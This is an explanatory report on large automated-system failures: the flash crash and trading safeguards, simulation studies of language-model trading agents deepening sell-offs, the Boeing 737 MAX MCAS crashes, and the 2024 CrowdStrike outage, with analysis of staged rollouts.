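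Trading looked busy, but much of it was high-speed programs passing the same contracts back and forth within seconds. In remarks reported by Euromoney's *Securities trading*, Gary Gensler, then chairman of the futures regulator, called this "hot potato volume" and pointed out that someone eventually had to hold the contracts for longer. Meanwhile, orders to buy a large fund that tracks the same index fell to a quarter of that morning's level, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

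At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers began to return, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. The original program kept selling until 2:51, though the market was rising by then. The timing strongly suggests the pause helped, though a single episode can't prove it. It also suggests that the lack of buyers mattered as much as the sales. The pause did not end all the trouble, because a second shortage of buyers had begun at about 2:45.

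### What trading halts can and cannot stop

CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that in June 2010 the SEC approved a rule to pause trading in a stock on every US exchange for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. US exchanges now use a system called Limit Up-Limit Down, which keeps the price of a large stock within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

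Halts like these give buyers time to return, but they would not have stopped Knight's router from sending more orders once trading resumed. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, addresses that kind of failure. It requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders, and orders that exceed preset financial limits, before they reach an exchange.

The rule had applied to Knight for about a year when the accident happened. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used leftover test data to generate live prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could also send bad orders.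 The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

### Trading agents built on language models

Many trading programs follow fixed rules, but people now also let agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, trade for them. Robinhood, a US brokerage, reported that AI agents were trading more than 150,000 accounts by September 2026. If such agents analyze the market in similar ways, they could all sell at once, as in the common shocks described earlier.

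There is some evidence that different AI models make similar judgments. A 2025 study by Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer roughly 60% of the time. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, looked for the same tendency in trading. They gave seven models 64 market situations and removed the part of each decision that could be explained by the gap between a share's price and its value. What remained was more similar among more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so using several suppliers may protect a market less than it seems to. But seven models make only 21 pairs, and a few unusual models could have influenced many of them.

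Agreement among AI traders can sometimes help. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for a single share and gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with AI agents. The price then followed the share's true value more closely. The result reversed when every agent read the same commentary, which claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With only agents trading, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. However, the commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured how readily they follow instructions. A mistaken data feed that gave no such instruction might do less damage.

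Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, studied deliberate hoaxes but also ran tests with no attacker. They asked three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, whether they would buy, sell or hold in various situations, then filled a simulated market with agents that made the same choices. Each agent held 300 shares and decided every four minutes. With no agents in the market, a large sale by an outside trader, modelled on one in 2010, lowered the price by 9.2%. With 400 DeepSeek agents, which often sold when they were losing money in a falling market, the price fell by 17.3%. With Google's model it fell by 10.8%, and with OpenAI's the fall stayed at 9.2% because those agents did not trade on price changes alone.

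Faster decisions deepened the fall, which reached 35.9% when the DeepSeek agents decided every minute. The price also fell too far when the bad news was true. If the share really lost 8% of its value, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners ended up worse off than investors who had kept their shares.

Limit Up-Limit Down reduced the 17.3% fall to 12.9%. Two simpler controls, each used on its own, brought it back to 9.2%. One froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after a sharp drop, without waiting for a language model to respond. The other stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%. When Wang and Saxena instead made agents sell their shares automatically at the same 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 tests, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past the limit. One drawback of the freeze was that it also halted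 trading in calm hours, about 0.6 to 2.4 times an hour for the models that traded.

Published designs seem to lack these controls. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic trading systems and found none that described a way to halt trading without input from the model. None of the seven with released code enforced a loss limit outside the model. But those releases are research prototypes that cannot place orders, and anyone who connected one to a US exchange would have to go through a broker subject to the market access rule.

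The simulations are better at comparing safeguards than at predicting the size of a crash. Both simulated markets trade one share, whose true value the researchers set, whereas real markets have many linked assets and traders who learn from what others do. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that such differences could make the effects larger or smaller. The size of the crash also depends heavily on the assumed buying power of traders who look for underpriced shares. When Wang and Saxena doubled that buying power, the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents shrank from 17.3% to 8.6%, and when they halved it, the fall grew to 31.6%. DeepSeek agents still deepened the crash by at least 3.5 percentage points in all 15 versions of the market they tested. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) calls flash crashes among similar agents "mechanistically plausible", and simulated markets cannot yet justify a stronger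 claim about real ones.

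## The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019: an automated decision that killed 346 people

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed because their software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading. Unlike the money that Knight Capital's router lost, which investors could replace, the harm was irreversible. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, had certified the aircraft only two years before the second crash.

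Two American investigations explain most of what went wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, and its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019) examines how Boeing had assessed the danger. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, draws on about 600,000 pages of records and is harshly critical of both Boeing and the FAA.

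### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when it was already high. This could cause a stall, in which a wing loses lift because its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make the MAX handle more like its predecessor. MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small movable wing at the tail.

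1. MCAS could act only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.
2. It took its reading from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, and switched to the other on the next flight.
3. If the reading passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.
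5. Once the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS returned the stabiliser to its earlier position.

With a working sensor, this process corrected itself, because lowering the nose also lowered the reading. But if the sensor was stuck at a high value, MCAS kept pushing the nose down, however far it had already dropped.

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a military tanker, the KC-46. According to the House committee, the tanker's version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power. Pilots could turn it off by pulling back on the stick.

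### What the pilots saw

The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic fitted a replacement sensor to the left side of the aircraft that read about 20 degrees too high. On the next flight, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and other warnings showed that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. Then MCAS began to push the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem. The captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor, and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. The captain later reported several of the warnings but not his use of the switches.

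A different crew took off the next morning with the same sensor. According to the NTSB, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds after the crew retracted the flaps. The pilots corrected it, and about five seconds later MCAS acted again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots countered each push but did not fully reverse the last few.

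On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59 degrees above the right one. The pilots received similar warnings. They countered the first nose-down command only partly and the second fully, then apparently used the cutout switches. But the stabiliser was still tilted nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric corrections, which suggests that someone had reconnected the motor. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

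### More power, less explanation

Boeing originally let MCAS move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing let MCAS act at lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Development was nearly complete by then, according to Bellamy's (2019) Aviation Today report on the Indonesian investigation.

A few hours after managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. He wrote that MCAS operated far outside normal flying conditions. The FAA official who approved the request did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether Boeing's pilot did.

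Boeing had a commercial reason to say little about MCAS, because it wanted pilots of earlier 737s to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training. In 2013 a group of employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing did give the FAA some information about MCAS, but the details went to separate groups of officials, and few people saw all of them.

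Boeing also meant every MAX to have an alert that told pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. A software mistake tied the alert to an optional display, so more than 80% of the aircraft had no working alert. Boeing identified the problem in August 2017 but planned to send the fix in 2020, together with a new model. A working alert could have led Lion Air's mechanics to the faulty sensor before the fatal flight, so in this case the danger came from updating the software too slowly.

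### A "major" hazard and a four-second response

Boeing classified possible failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, with "catastrophic" reserved for failures expected to kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. It rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the category for unlikely failures that might make the aircraft harder to control or add to the pilots' work. That rating did not require a backup such as a second sensor.

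Boeing gave the lower rating because it assumed pilots would recognise the movement as a runaway stabiliser, a known fault in which the motor keeps turning, and follow the usual procedure within four seconds. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. But the NTSB found that Boeing had not simulated the sensor failure itself, so the test pilots did not face the shaking control column or the conflicting airspeed and altitude readings that made the problem harder for the Lion Air and Ethiopian crews to diagnose.

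Boeing repeated the pilot tests after increasing MCAS's power and kept the same rating. It did not redo a separate analysis of how single and multiple failures could affect the redesigned MCAS. Its engineers and test pilots judged that repeated activations would be no worse than one. But Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot did not counter.

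Little evidence supported the four-second assumption. An international team of aviation regulators found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on pilots' reaction times, and Boeing had evidence against the assumption. In a simulator session in 2012, one of its pilots responded in about four seconds, but another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the hazard rating in case some pilots were too slow. Boeing recorded the slow response in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but it could find no record that it had told the FAA.

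The slow response in the 2012 session was a good reason to run more tests, even though one response cannot show how often crews would fail. Boeing raised the limit on MCAS after that session, which made the case for more tests stronger.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to consider every warning that might accompany a failure, and to protect the aircraft if pilots respond differently than expected. It also asked for better ways to test assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit systems that show the most urgent action when many alarms sound at once.

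### How the software could meet its specification

MCAS worked as its detailed design specified. When the sensor reading showed a high angle of attack, it moved the stabiliser to push the nose down, and it repeated the command if the reading stayed high. A test that fed it a high reading and checked for a nose-down movement would have passed. The flaw was in the design, which had no rule to compare the two sensors and reject an implausible reading.

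In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS. In June 2016 another wrongly assured colleagues that MCAS would shut down if the data were faulty. The chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

MCAS broke two of Boeing's broader requirements, that it should not interfere with recovery from a dive or have any "objectionable interaction" with the piloting. But testing for an objectionable interaction requires an assumption about how the pilots will behave. Boeing used the same optimistic assumption about pilots in the design, the hazard rating and the tests, so checking one against another could not expose it.

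In a draft review written a month before the Ethiopian crash, FAA staff found no violation of the regulations, although they noted some questionable assumptions. The House committee took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate. In its response to the Indonesian report, Boeing said the redesigned MCAS would act only if both sensors agreed, and only once in response to a false reading. It also said pilots would always be able to overpower MCAS by pulling back on the control column.

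### How much the crews and mechanics contributed

Investigators agree that MCAS contributed to both crashes, but they disagree about how much the people involved contributed. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, listed nine contributing factors in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). According to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), they included MCAS's reliance on one sensor and the incomplete maintenance log.

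A repair shop in Florida had set the replacement sensor 21 degrees out of alignment, PBS reported, and investigators could not establish whether mechanics had tested it properly after fitting it. Photographs supposedly documenting the work showed a different aircraft. The FAA later revoked the shop's certificate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Even so, KNKT's chairman told reporters that "everything points back to the manufacturer", according to The Phnom Penh Post.

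The Ethiopian crash caused a sharper dispute. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published the official account, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). Its probable-cause finding, as reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, attributes the crash to MCAS's repeated commands and the false sensor reading. Flightradar24 observed that the Ethiopian investigators did not address the crew's actions.

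The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its comments after the Ethiopian bureau left them out of its report. The NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. It also called the Ethiopian finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent information to every MAX operator four months before the crash.

France's accident investigation agency, the BEA (2023), agreed with the Ethiopian investigators about MCAS but wanted more analysis of the crew's performance, especially before MCAS activated. The BEA's summary, *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, lists "inappropriate" crew actions alongside the damaged sensor and MCAS. Some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance played a greater role than the design, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led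 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

The House committee put more weight on the pilots' experience. Both Lion Air pilots had flown 737s for more than 4,000 hours, and the Ethiopian captain for more than 5,500, though the Ethiopian first officer had only 207 hours. But pilots could not have learned about the MAX's automated function by flying older 737s, which did not have it.

The criticism of the crew is more convincing for the second crash. In November 2018 the FAA had ordered a flight manual change telling pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The Ethiopian crew apparently turned the motor back on. Their government owned the airline and led the investigation, which gave it a reason to play down such mistakes. The NTSB represented the United States, where the aircraft was built, but the BEA had no obvious reason to protect an American company whose main rival,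 Airbus, is based in France.

A better response by the pilots might have saved either aircraft, but that does not excuse Boeing's design, which relied on ordinary crews to diagnose a confusing emergency within seconds. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between such assumptions and what the crews experienced, and stressed that the NTSB did not analyse the pilots' actions in its 2019 recommendations.

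### Why the toll was hundreds and not thousands

Every MAX had the same flaw, but it had no effect unless a sensor failed in a particular way. One aircraft's broken sensor could not affect another aircraft, and a false reading did not always cause a crash. The earlier Lion Air flight had one and landed safely. The two crashes were more than four months apart, which gave people time to act.

In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that without a redesign of MCAS, the MAX would have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, killing over 2,900 people. They assumed that the fleet would have 4,800 aircraft and that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly. The FAA still let the MAX keep flying while waiting for new software, which it expected by July 2019.

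A rough calculation shows why that may have looked acceptable. Spread evenly over the fleet and the 30 years, the estimate comes to

15 / (4,800 × 30) ≈ 0.0001 crashes per aircraft per year.

For just under 400 aircraft over seven months, this gives about 0.02 expected crashes, or roughly a 2% chance of another disaster before the repair. The real fleet would have grown gradually, so the figure is only a guide. It also depends heavily on the assumption that 1% of crews would fail to respond correctly. If 10% failed and nothing else changed, the expected number of crashes would be ten times as high. Two of the three flights that the NTSB examined crashed. Three flights are too few to establish a rate, particularly as investigators found them because of the crashes, but they fit poorly with a failure rate of 1%.

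Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes. By then 59 airlines had 387 of them. Within two days of the second crash, authorities in countries including China, Australia, Britain and Germany had grounded the MAX. The FAA waited until 13 March, when Boeing showed officials that the two flights had followed similar paths and that a part from the wreckage indicated the flaps were retracted, as they had to be for MCAS to operate.

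Grounding worked because regulators knew where the aircraft were and could forbid them to take off. It removed the danger from the whole fleet before anyone had fixed the software. But it depends on having time to act between accidents. Knight Capital's router, for example, did most of its damage before people could have met to decide on a response.

### If one update changed a whole fleet

MCAS was part of the MAX from its first passenger flight. If Boeing had instead added it to all 387 aircraft in one night, the danger the next morning would have been much the same, because a crash would still have required a failed sensor. A fault that occurred in every normal flight, or at a particular date and time, would be far more dangerous.

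If such a fault struck while a third of the 387 aircraft were in the air, each with 150 people on board, it would endanger 129 × 150 = 19,350 people, and a grounding order would come too late for them. This is an extreme case, because aircraft normally receive new flight-control software on the ground, after regulators have approved it, and a fault that affected every flight would probably appear in testing. A fault triggered only on a particular date could be harder to find.

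Cars are closer to the case in which every machine changes at once, because manufacturers can update large numbers of them wirelessly. In October 2025 Stellantis, which makes Jeeps, sent an update to Wrangler 4xe hybrids. Some owners reported that their cars then lost power while driving, in some cases at motorway speed. Stellantis withdrew the update and sent a repair. No sensor had to break first, so the update could create the same danger in many cars over a single weekend.

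A loss of power is usually less deadly than a dive, because the driver may be able to steer to the side of the road. Suppose a manufacturer updates a million cars overnight, one in 1,000 loses power at speed the next day, and one in 100 of those failures kills someone:

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10 deaths.

If the manufacturer updated only 1% of the cars first and stopped after the early reports, the expected number of deaths would be 0.1. These figures are invented. A fault that disabled the brakes could kill far more people.

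UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, sets rules for vehicle software updates in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply it. Manufacturers must check whether an update affects safety, keep records of each vehicle's software and tell owners about wireless updates. If an installation fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to return to the earlier version or enter a safe state. Manufacturers must also prevent the car from being driven during installation if that would be dangerous.

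These rules cover failed installations more thoroughly than updates that install correctly and then malfunction on the road, as owners described in the Jeep case. They do not require manufacturers to release updates in stages. The United States does not apply the regulation. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and the federal road safety agency can order a recall once it finds a defect. Like the grounding of an aircraft fleet, a recall usually follows evidence of danger, but people can normally keep driving the cars in the meantime.

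## CrowdStrike, 2024: one configuration file and 8.5 million crashed computers

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration update to Windows computers running Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million machines, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks. Computers all over the world crashed on the same day because the file needed no second failure to trigger the fault, whereas the flaw in the 737 MAX had no effect until a sensor broke, so the two plane crashes came months apart.

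CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The file affected only Windows machines that had a recent version of Falcon and were online during those 78 minutes. The 8.5 million crashed computers average out to about 109,000 for each minute the file was available.

### Twenty-one fields and twenty inputs

The part of Falcon that runs on each computer is called the sensor. CrowdStrike released new sensor code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small files of patterns that the sensor used to detect suspicious activity. These files did not go through the staged release, and customers could not delay them.

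CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when version 7.11 of the sensor introduced a new template. Engineers fill in a template's fields with patterns, and the sensor compares each pattern with a piece of data about what the computer is doing. The new template was meant to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. Its definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied data for only 20.

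The mismatch did no harm as long as the 21st field held a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything. CrowdStrike's automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in that field. The template also passed a stress test on 5 March. CrowdStrike sent out one completed form that day and three more in April, and all four worked on customers' machines.

On 19 July CrowdStrike sent two more forms, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. Before release, a program called the validator had compared the forms with the written definition, which listed 21 fields, and passed them. CrowdStrike relied on the validator, the stress test in March and the four earlier successes, and did not try the new file on a sensor first.

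The next time Windows reported activity on a named pipe, the sensor looked for the 21st item in a list of 20. It read whatever number came after the end of the list in memory, an error called an out-of-bounds read, and treated that number as the address of the missing data. The number passed the code's check that the address was not blank, but it pointed to memory that the program could not use.

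If an ordinary program makes this mistake, Windows can close it and keep running. But the sensor's driver runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where the same mistake stops the whole computer. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) confirms the out-of-bounds read from the company's own crash reports and explains why security companies accept the danger of working in the kernel. A driver there can observe the whole system, start early enough to catch malicious software that loads before ordinary programs, and resist attackers who try to switch it off.

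SecurityWeek pointed out that Microsoft's hardware laboratory had tested and signed CrowdStrike's driver. But those tests used the pattern files that existed at the time, so they could not cover a file CrowdStrike wrote months later.

### Repairing computers that could not start

Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it. But many that had already crashed could not download the correction, because the driver loads so early that it crashed them again before they could finish. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave customers a manual procedure for these machines. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* describes how someone had to start each one in safe mode, a stripped-down version of Windows, and delete the faulty file.

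The repair was simple but had to be repeated on many machines. Delta Air Lines reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*. If each reset took 15 minutes, which is a guess, the work would have taken 10,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for 250 people. Microsoft assigned more than 5,000 support engineers to help customers and released a recovery tool (Microsoft, 2024).

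Most companies recovered within days, though ITPro reports that some took weeks. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) states that the number of Windows sensors online had returned to more than 97% of its level in the week before the update by 24 July, and to about 99% by 29 July. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

CrowdStrike's 97% figure covered all its Windows sensors, including those on computers that never crashed. News reports sometimes treated it as the share of crashed computers that had recovered. If half of the computers had crashed, for example, and 3% of the total were still offline, then 6% of the crashed computers had not recovered.

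### What the damage figures measure

The figure of 8.5 million machines comes from Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), published the day after the crash. Microsoft said this was less than 1% of all Windows machines but did not explain how it made the estimate. Its crash reports, which come only from customers who choose to share them, recorded more than 4 million crashes on more than 2 million machines, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft is Working with the Security Industry to Prevent Another CrowdStrike Outage*. The number of machines was therefore certainly in the millions, but the reports only partly support the figure of 8.5 million.

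The best-known estimate of the cost is $5.4 billion, which covers only the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and excludes Microsoft. Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services and sells insurance against outages, published the estimate on 24 July, while some customers were still repairing their computers. *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) bases the figure on a model of direct losses, not on companies' accounts. The estimate leaves out the knock-on losses of other businesses, so Parametrix expected the full cost to be higher.

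About a quarter of Fortune 500 companies suffered disruption, at an average cost of $44 million each. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates losses of $1.94 billion for healthcare companies, $1.15 billion for banks and about $860 million for six airlines. The airline figure may be too low. Gizmodo reported that Delta alone later claimed $550 million in lost revenue and extra costs, less $50 million it saved on fuel. That net loss of $500 million would be 58% of Parametrix's total for all six airlines. Delta is suing CrowdStrike, though, so it has a reason to claim a high figure.

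Insurance covered only a small part of the loss. Parametrix expected insurers to pay between $540 million and $1.08 billion, based on its own estimate of the total loss and the 10–20% insured share found in past studies. CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, gave a wider range of $400 million to $1.5 billion, according to CIO Dive. Apart from any exclusions in their policies, large companies usually bear the first part of a loss themselves and have low coverage limits.

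Sources disagree on how many flights were cancelled. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) gives 7,000 for Delta alone, while ITPro gives 5,000. A widely read essay from the week after the outage put the total for all airlines at nearly 7,000. If Delta alone cancelled 7,000, the worldwide total must have been higher, because other airlines cancelled flights too.

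Some of the most worrying disruption was in hospitals. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, 45,000 computers crashed and staff kept records on paper. Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* also cites a 2025 JAMA study that found network disruptions at 759 American hospitals. That count doesn't measure how badly the outage affected patients, because a disruption might have stopped doctors from viewing scans or affected only a billing page.

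Nobody has established that the outage killed anyone, but it may have. It took down hospital computers and some emergency call systems, and a death after a delayed ambulance or test result is hard to trace to a software fault. To look for such deaths, researchers would have to compare patients at affected hospitals with similar patients elsewhere or in ordinary weeks. Whether or not anyone died, one file interrupted medical care in hundreds of places on the same day.

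### What a staged rollout buys

Suppose a defect shows on a fraction p of all machines, and a supplier first tries the update on n machines picked at random. Each test machine has a probability of 1 − p of working normally, so all of them work with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one fails and reveals the defect is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

CrowdStrike's July file is an example of a high p. Delta's lawyers argue that a test on a single computer would have exposed the fault. Even if the file had crashed only 90% of machines, one test machine would have revealed the fault with a probability of 90%, and three would have done so with a probability of

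1 − 0.1³ = 0.999.

The same defect had a p of zero between February and July. The mismatch was already in the sensor, which had gone through a staged rollout, but every form that used the template had a wildcard in the 21st field. The formula therefore gives zero however large n is, and CrowdStrike could have watched every customer's computer during those months without seeing a crash from this defect. Only a test with something other than a wildcard in that field would have found it.

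Many faults fall between these extremes. If a fault affects a small fraction p of machines, a supplier needs to test about 3/p machines to have a 95% chance of seeing it. That means about 300 machines for a fault on one in 100, and about 30,000 for a fault on one in 10,000. Few suppliers own 30,000 computers, but sending the update first to 1% of the 8.5 million machines would reach 85,000, enough to reveal the rarer fault almost every time.

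Releasing the file to 1% of machines first would also have limited the damage to about 85,000 crashed machines, assuming CrowdStrike noticed the crashes and stopped there. A staged release takes longer, and some changes to complex software need months of it, but this fault appeared quickly. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes even though it had not planned a first stage to monitor, so a pause of two or three hours would probably have been enough.

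The formula assumes that the test machines resemble everyone else's and that someone notices when they fail. A supplier's own laptops may all have the same settings, in which case testing a thousand of them reveals little more than testing one. Random selection can also put a hospital's main server and its backup in the first 1%, so that a bad update could take down both at once. The first stage should therefore include many kinds of machine but avoid those whose owners could not cope with a crash.

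### Fast security updates and the case for making them automatic

Security companies have a good reason to release updates quickly. CrowdStrike (2024) argued that frequent updates let its products adapt quickly to new threats, and a customer who waits for more testing remains exposed in the meantime. A patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the weakness the patch repairs. One reader of Schneier's weblog, discussed below, claimed that some attackers release malicious software within 20 minutes of a patch. He gave no evidence for that figure, but the danger is real and grows as AI tools find more flaws that need patching.

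However, CrowdStrike sent the July file to gather data on possible new attack techniques, not to repair a flaw or block an attack that was already spreading. A few hours' delay would have done customers very little harm.

A rough calculation shows when a pause is worthwhile. Suppose one pattern file in 10,000 causes a $5.4 billion outage, and releasing files to 1% of machines first prevents 99% of that loss. The average saving per file is

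$5.4 billion × 0.99 / 10,000 ≈ $535,000.

A pause is worthwhile if the extra attacks it allows cost customers less than this on average. The failure rate is invented, but the comparison still helps a supplier decide which files to delay. A file that only collects data should almost always wait, whereas one that blocks an attack already spreading through thousands of companies may be worth sending at once. A supplier could keep a fast route for such emergencies and use the slower one for everything else.

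Automatic updates make the most sense for customers who have nobody to test them. A small clinic may have no computer staff, and if it had to approve every change, its computers might run for months with known weaknesses. A supplier can test each update once for thousands of such customers.

Large organisations have more reason to object, because they know which of their machines must not fail and can test an update on spare ones first. Delta says in its lawsuit that it had not turned on automatic updates and that CrowdStrike forced the file onto its machines anyway, according to ITPro's *CrowdStrike prepares for battle as Delta given go-ahead for outage lawsuit*. But if customers are given a choice and all wait for someone else to install an update first, nobody finds the fault.

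A staged rollout can also be automatic, which would protect the clinic without requiring it to approve anything. Large customers could ask to be in a later group, as long as enough others got the update first.

### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike announced a change for each of the six weaknesses it found in its own process.

| Weakness | CrowdStrike's change |
|---|---|
| Nobody compared the template's 21 fields with the sensor's 20 inputs | From 27 July 2024, the software that builds the sensor checks that the numbers match |
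| The sensor could read past the end of its list | A repair due by 9 August adds a check on the list's length and supplies the missing input |
| The tests used only a wildcard in the 21st field | Automated tests try a specific pattern in every field |
| The validator assumed that the sensor supplied 21 inputs | New checks, due by 19 August, reject patterns that have no data to match |
| CrowdStrike did not test each new pattern file on a sensor | It tests every file before release |
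| Every customer received pattern files at once | Files go to a small group first and then to larger ones, with a pause after each |

Checking the number of fields prevents this particular mistake. The staged rollout is probably more important, because it also gives some protection against mistakes nobody at CrowdStrike has thought of. Customers can now choose when and where they receive pattern files, and CrowdStrike hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

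Microsoft hosted a meeting of security companies in September 2024. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) reports that they discussed how Microsoft releases its own updates safely and which tools and data they could share. Security Boulevard's *After CrowdStrike Crash, Microsoft Mulls New Windows Security Tools* (2024) reports that Microsoft also planned to let security products do more of their work outside the kernel. An error outside the kernel would usually stop one program instead of the whole computer.

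Moving a security product out of the kernel is difficult because it must start early and resist attempts to disable it. CrowdStrike wrote in its August 2024 analysis that Windows needed significant further work before it could support a robust security product that didn't rely on a kernel driver for at least some of its functions.

### Where the lawsuits stand

CrowdStrike has won two of the main cases against it. Its shareholders accused it of misleading them about how well it tested its software. A federal judge found that they had not credibly shown an intent to defraud, according to Techzine's *CrowdStrike wins in lawsuit with shareholders over outage*. He dismissed their case in January 2026, and they did not appeal, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* in CrowdStrike's annual report. Airline passengers also sued over delayed and cancelled flights. A court dismissed their claim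 in 2025, and the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal on 20 May 2026.

Delta's lawsuit is the largest remaining threat to CrowdStrike. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let the airline pursue its claims of gross negligence and computer trespass but dismissed part of its fraud claim. According to CrowdStrike's annual report, filed in March 2026, the two sides were still gathering evidence.

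One disagreement between Delta and CrowdStrike is about what the pattern file was. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike changed sensitive kernel-level programming and deliberately avoided the certification this required. CrowdStrike says the file was configuration data, not code. Both descriptions of the file are partly true, because it held only settings, but those settings changed what a program in the kernel did.

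Even if Delta wins, it may recover much less than it lost. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects Georgia law to limit any damages to "single-digit millions of dollars", according to ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*. An expert quoted by Security Management said that most security companies' contracts exclude or cap such damages. CrowdStrike also filed its own lawsuit, blaming Delta's negligence for the excessive number of cancellations.

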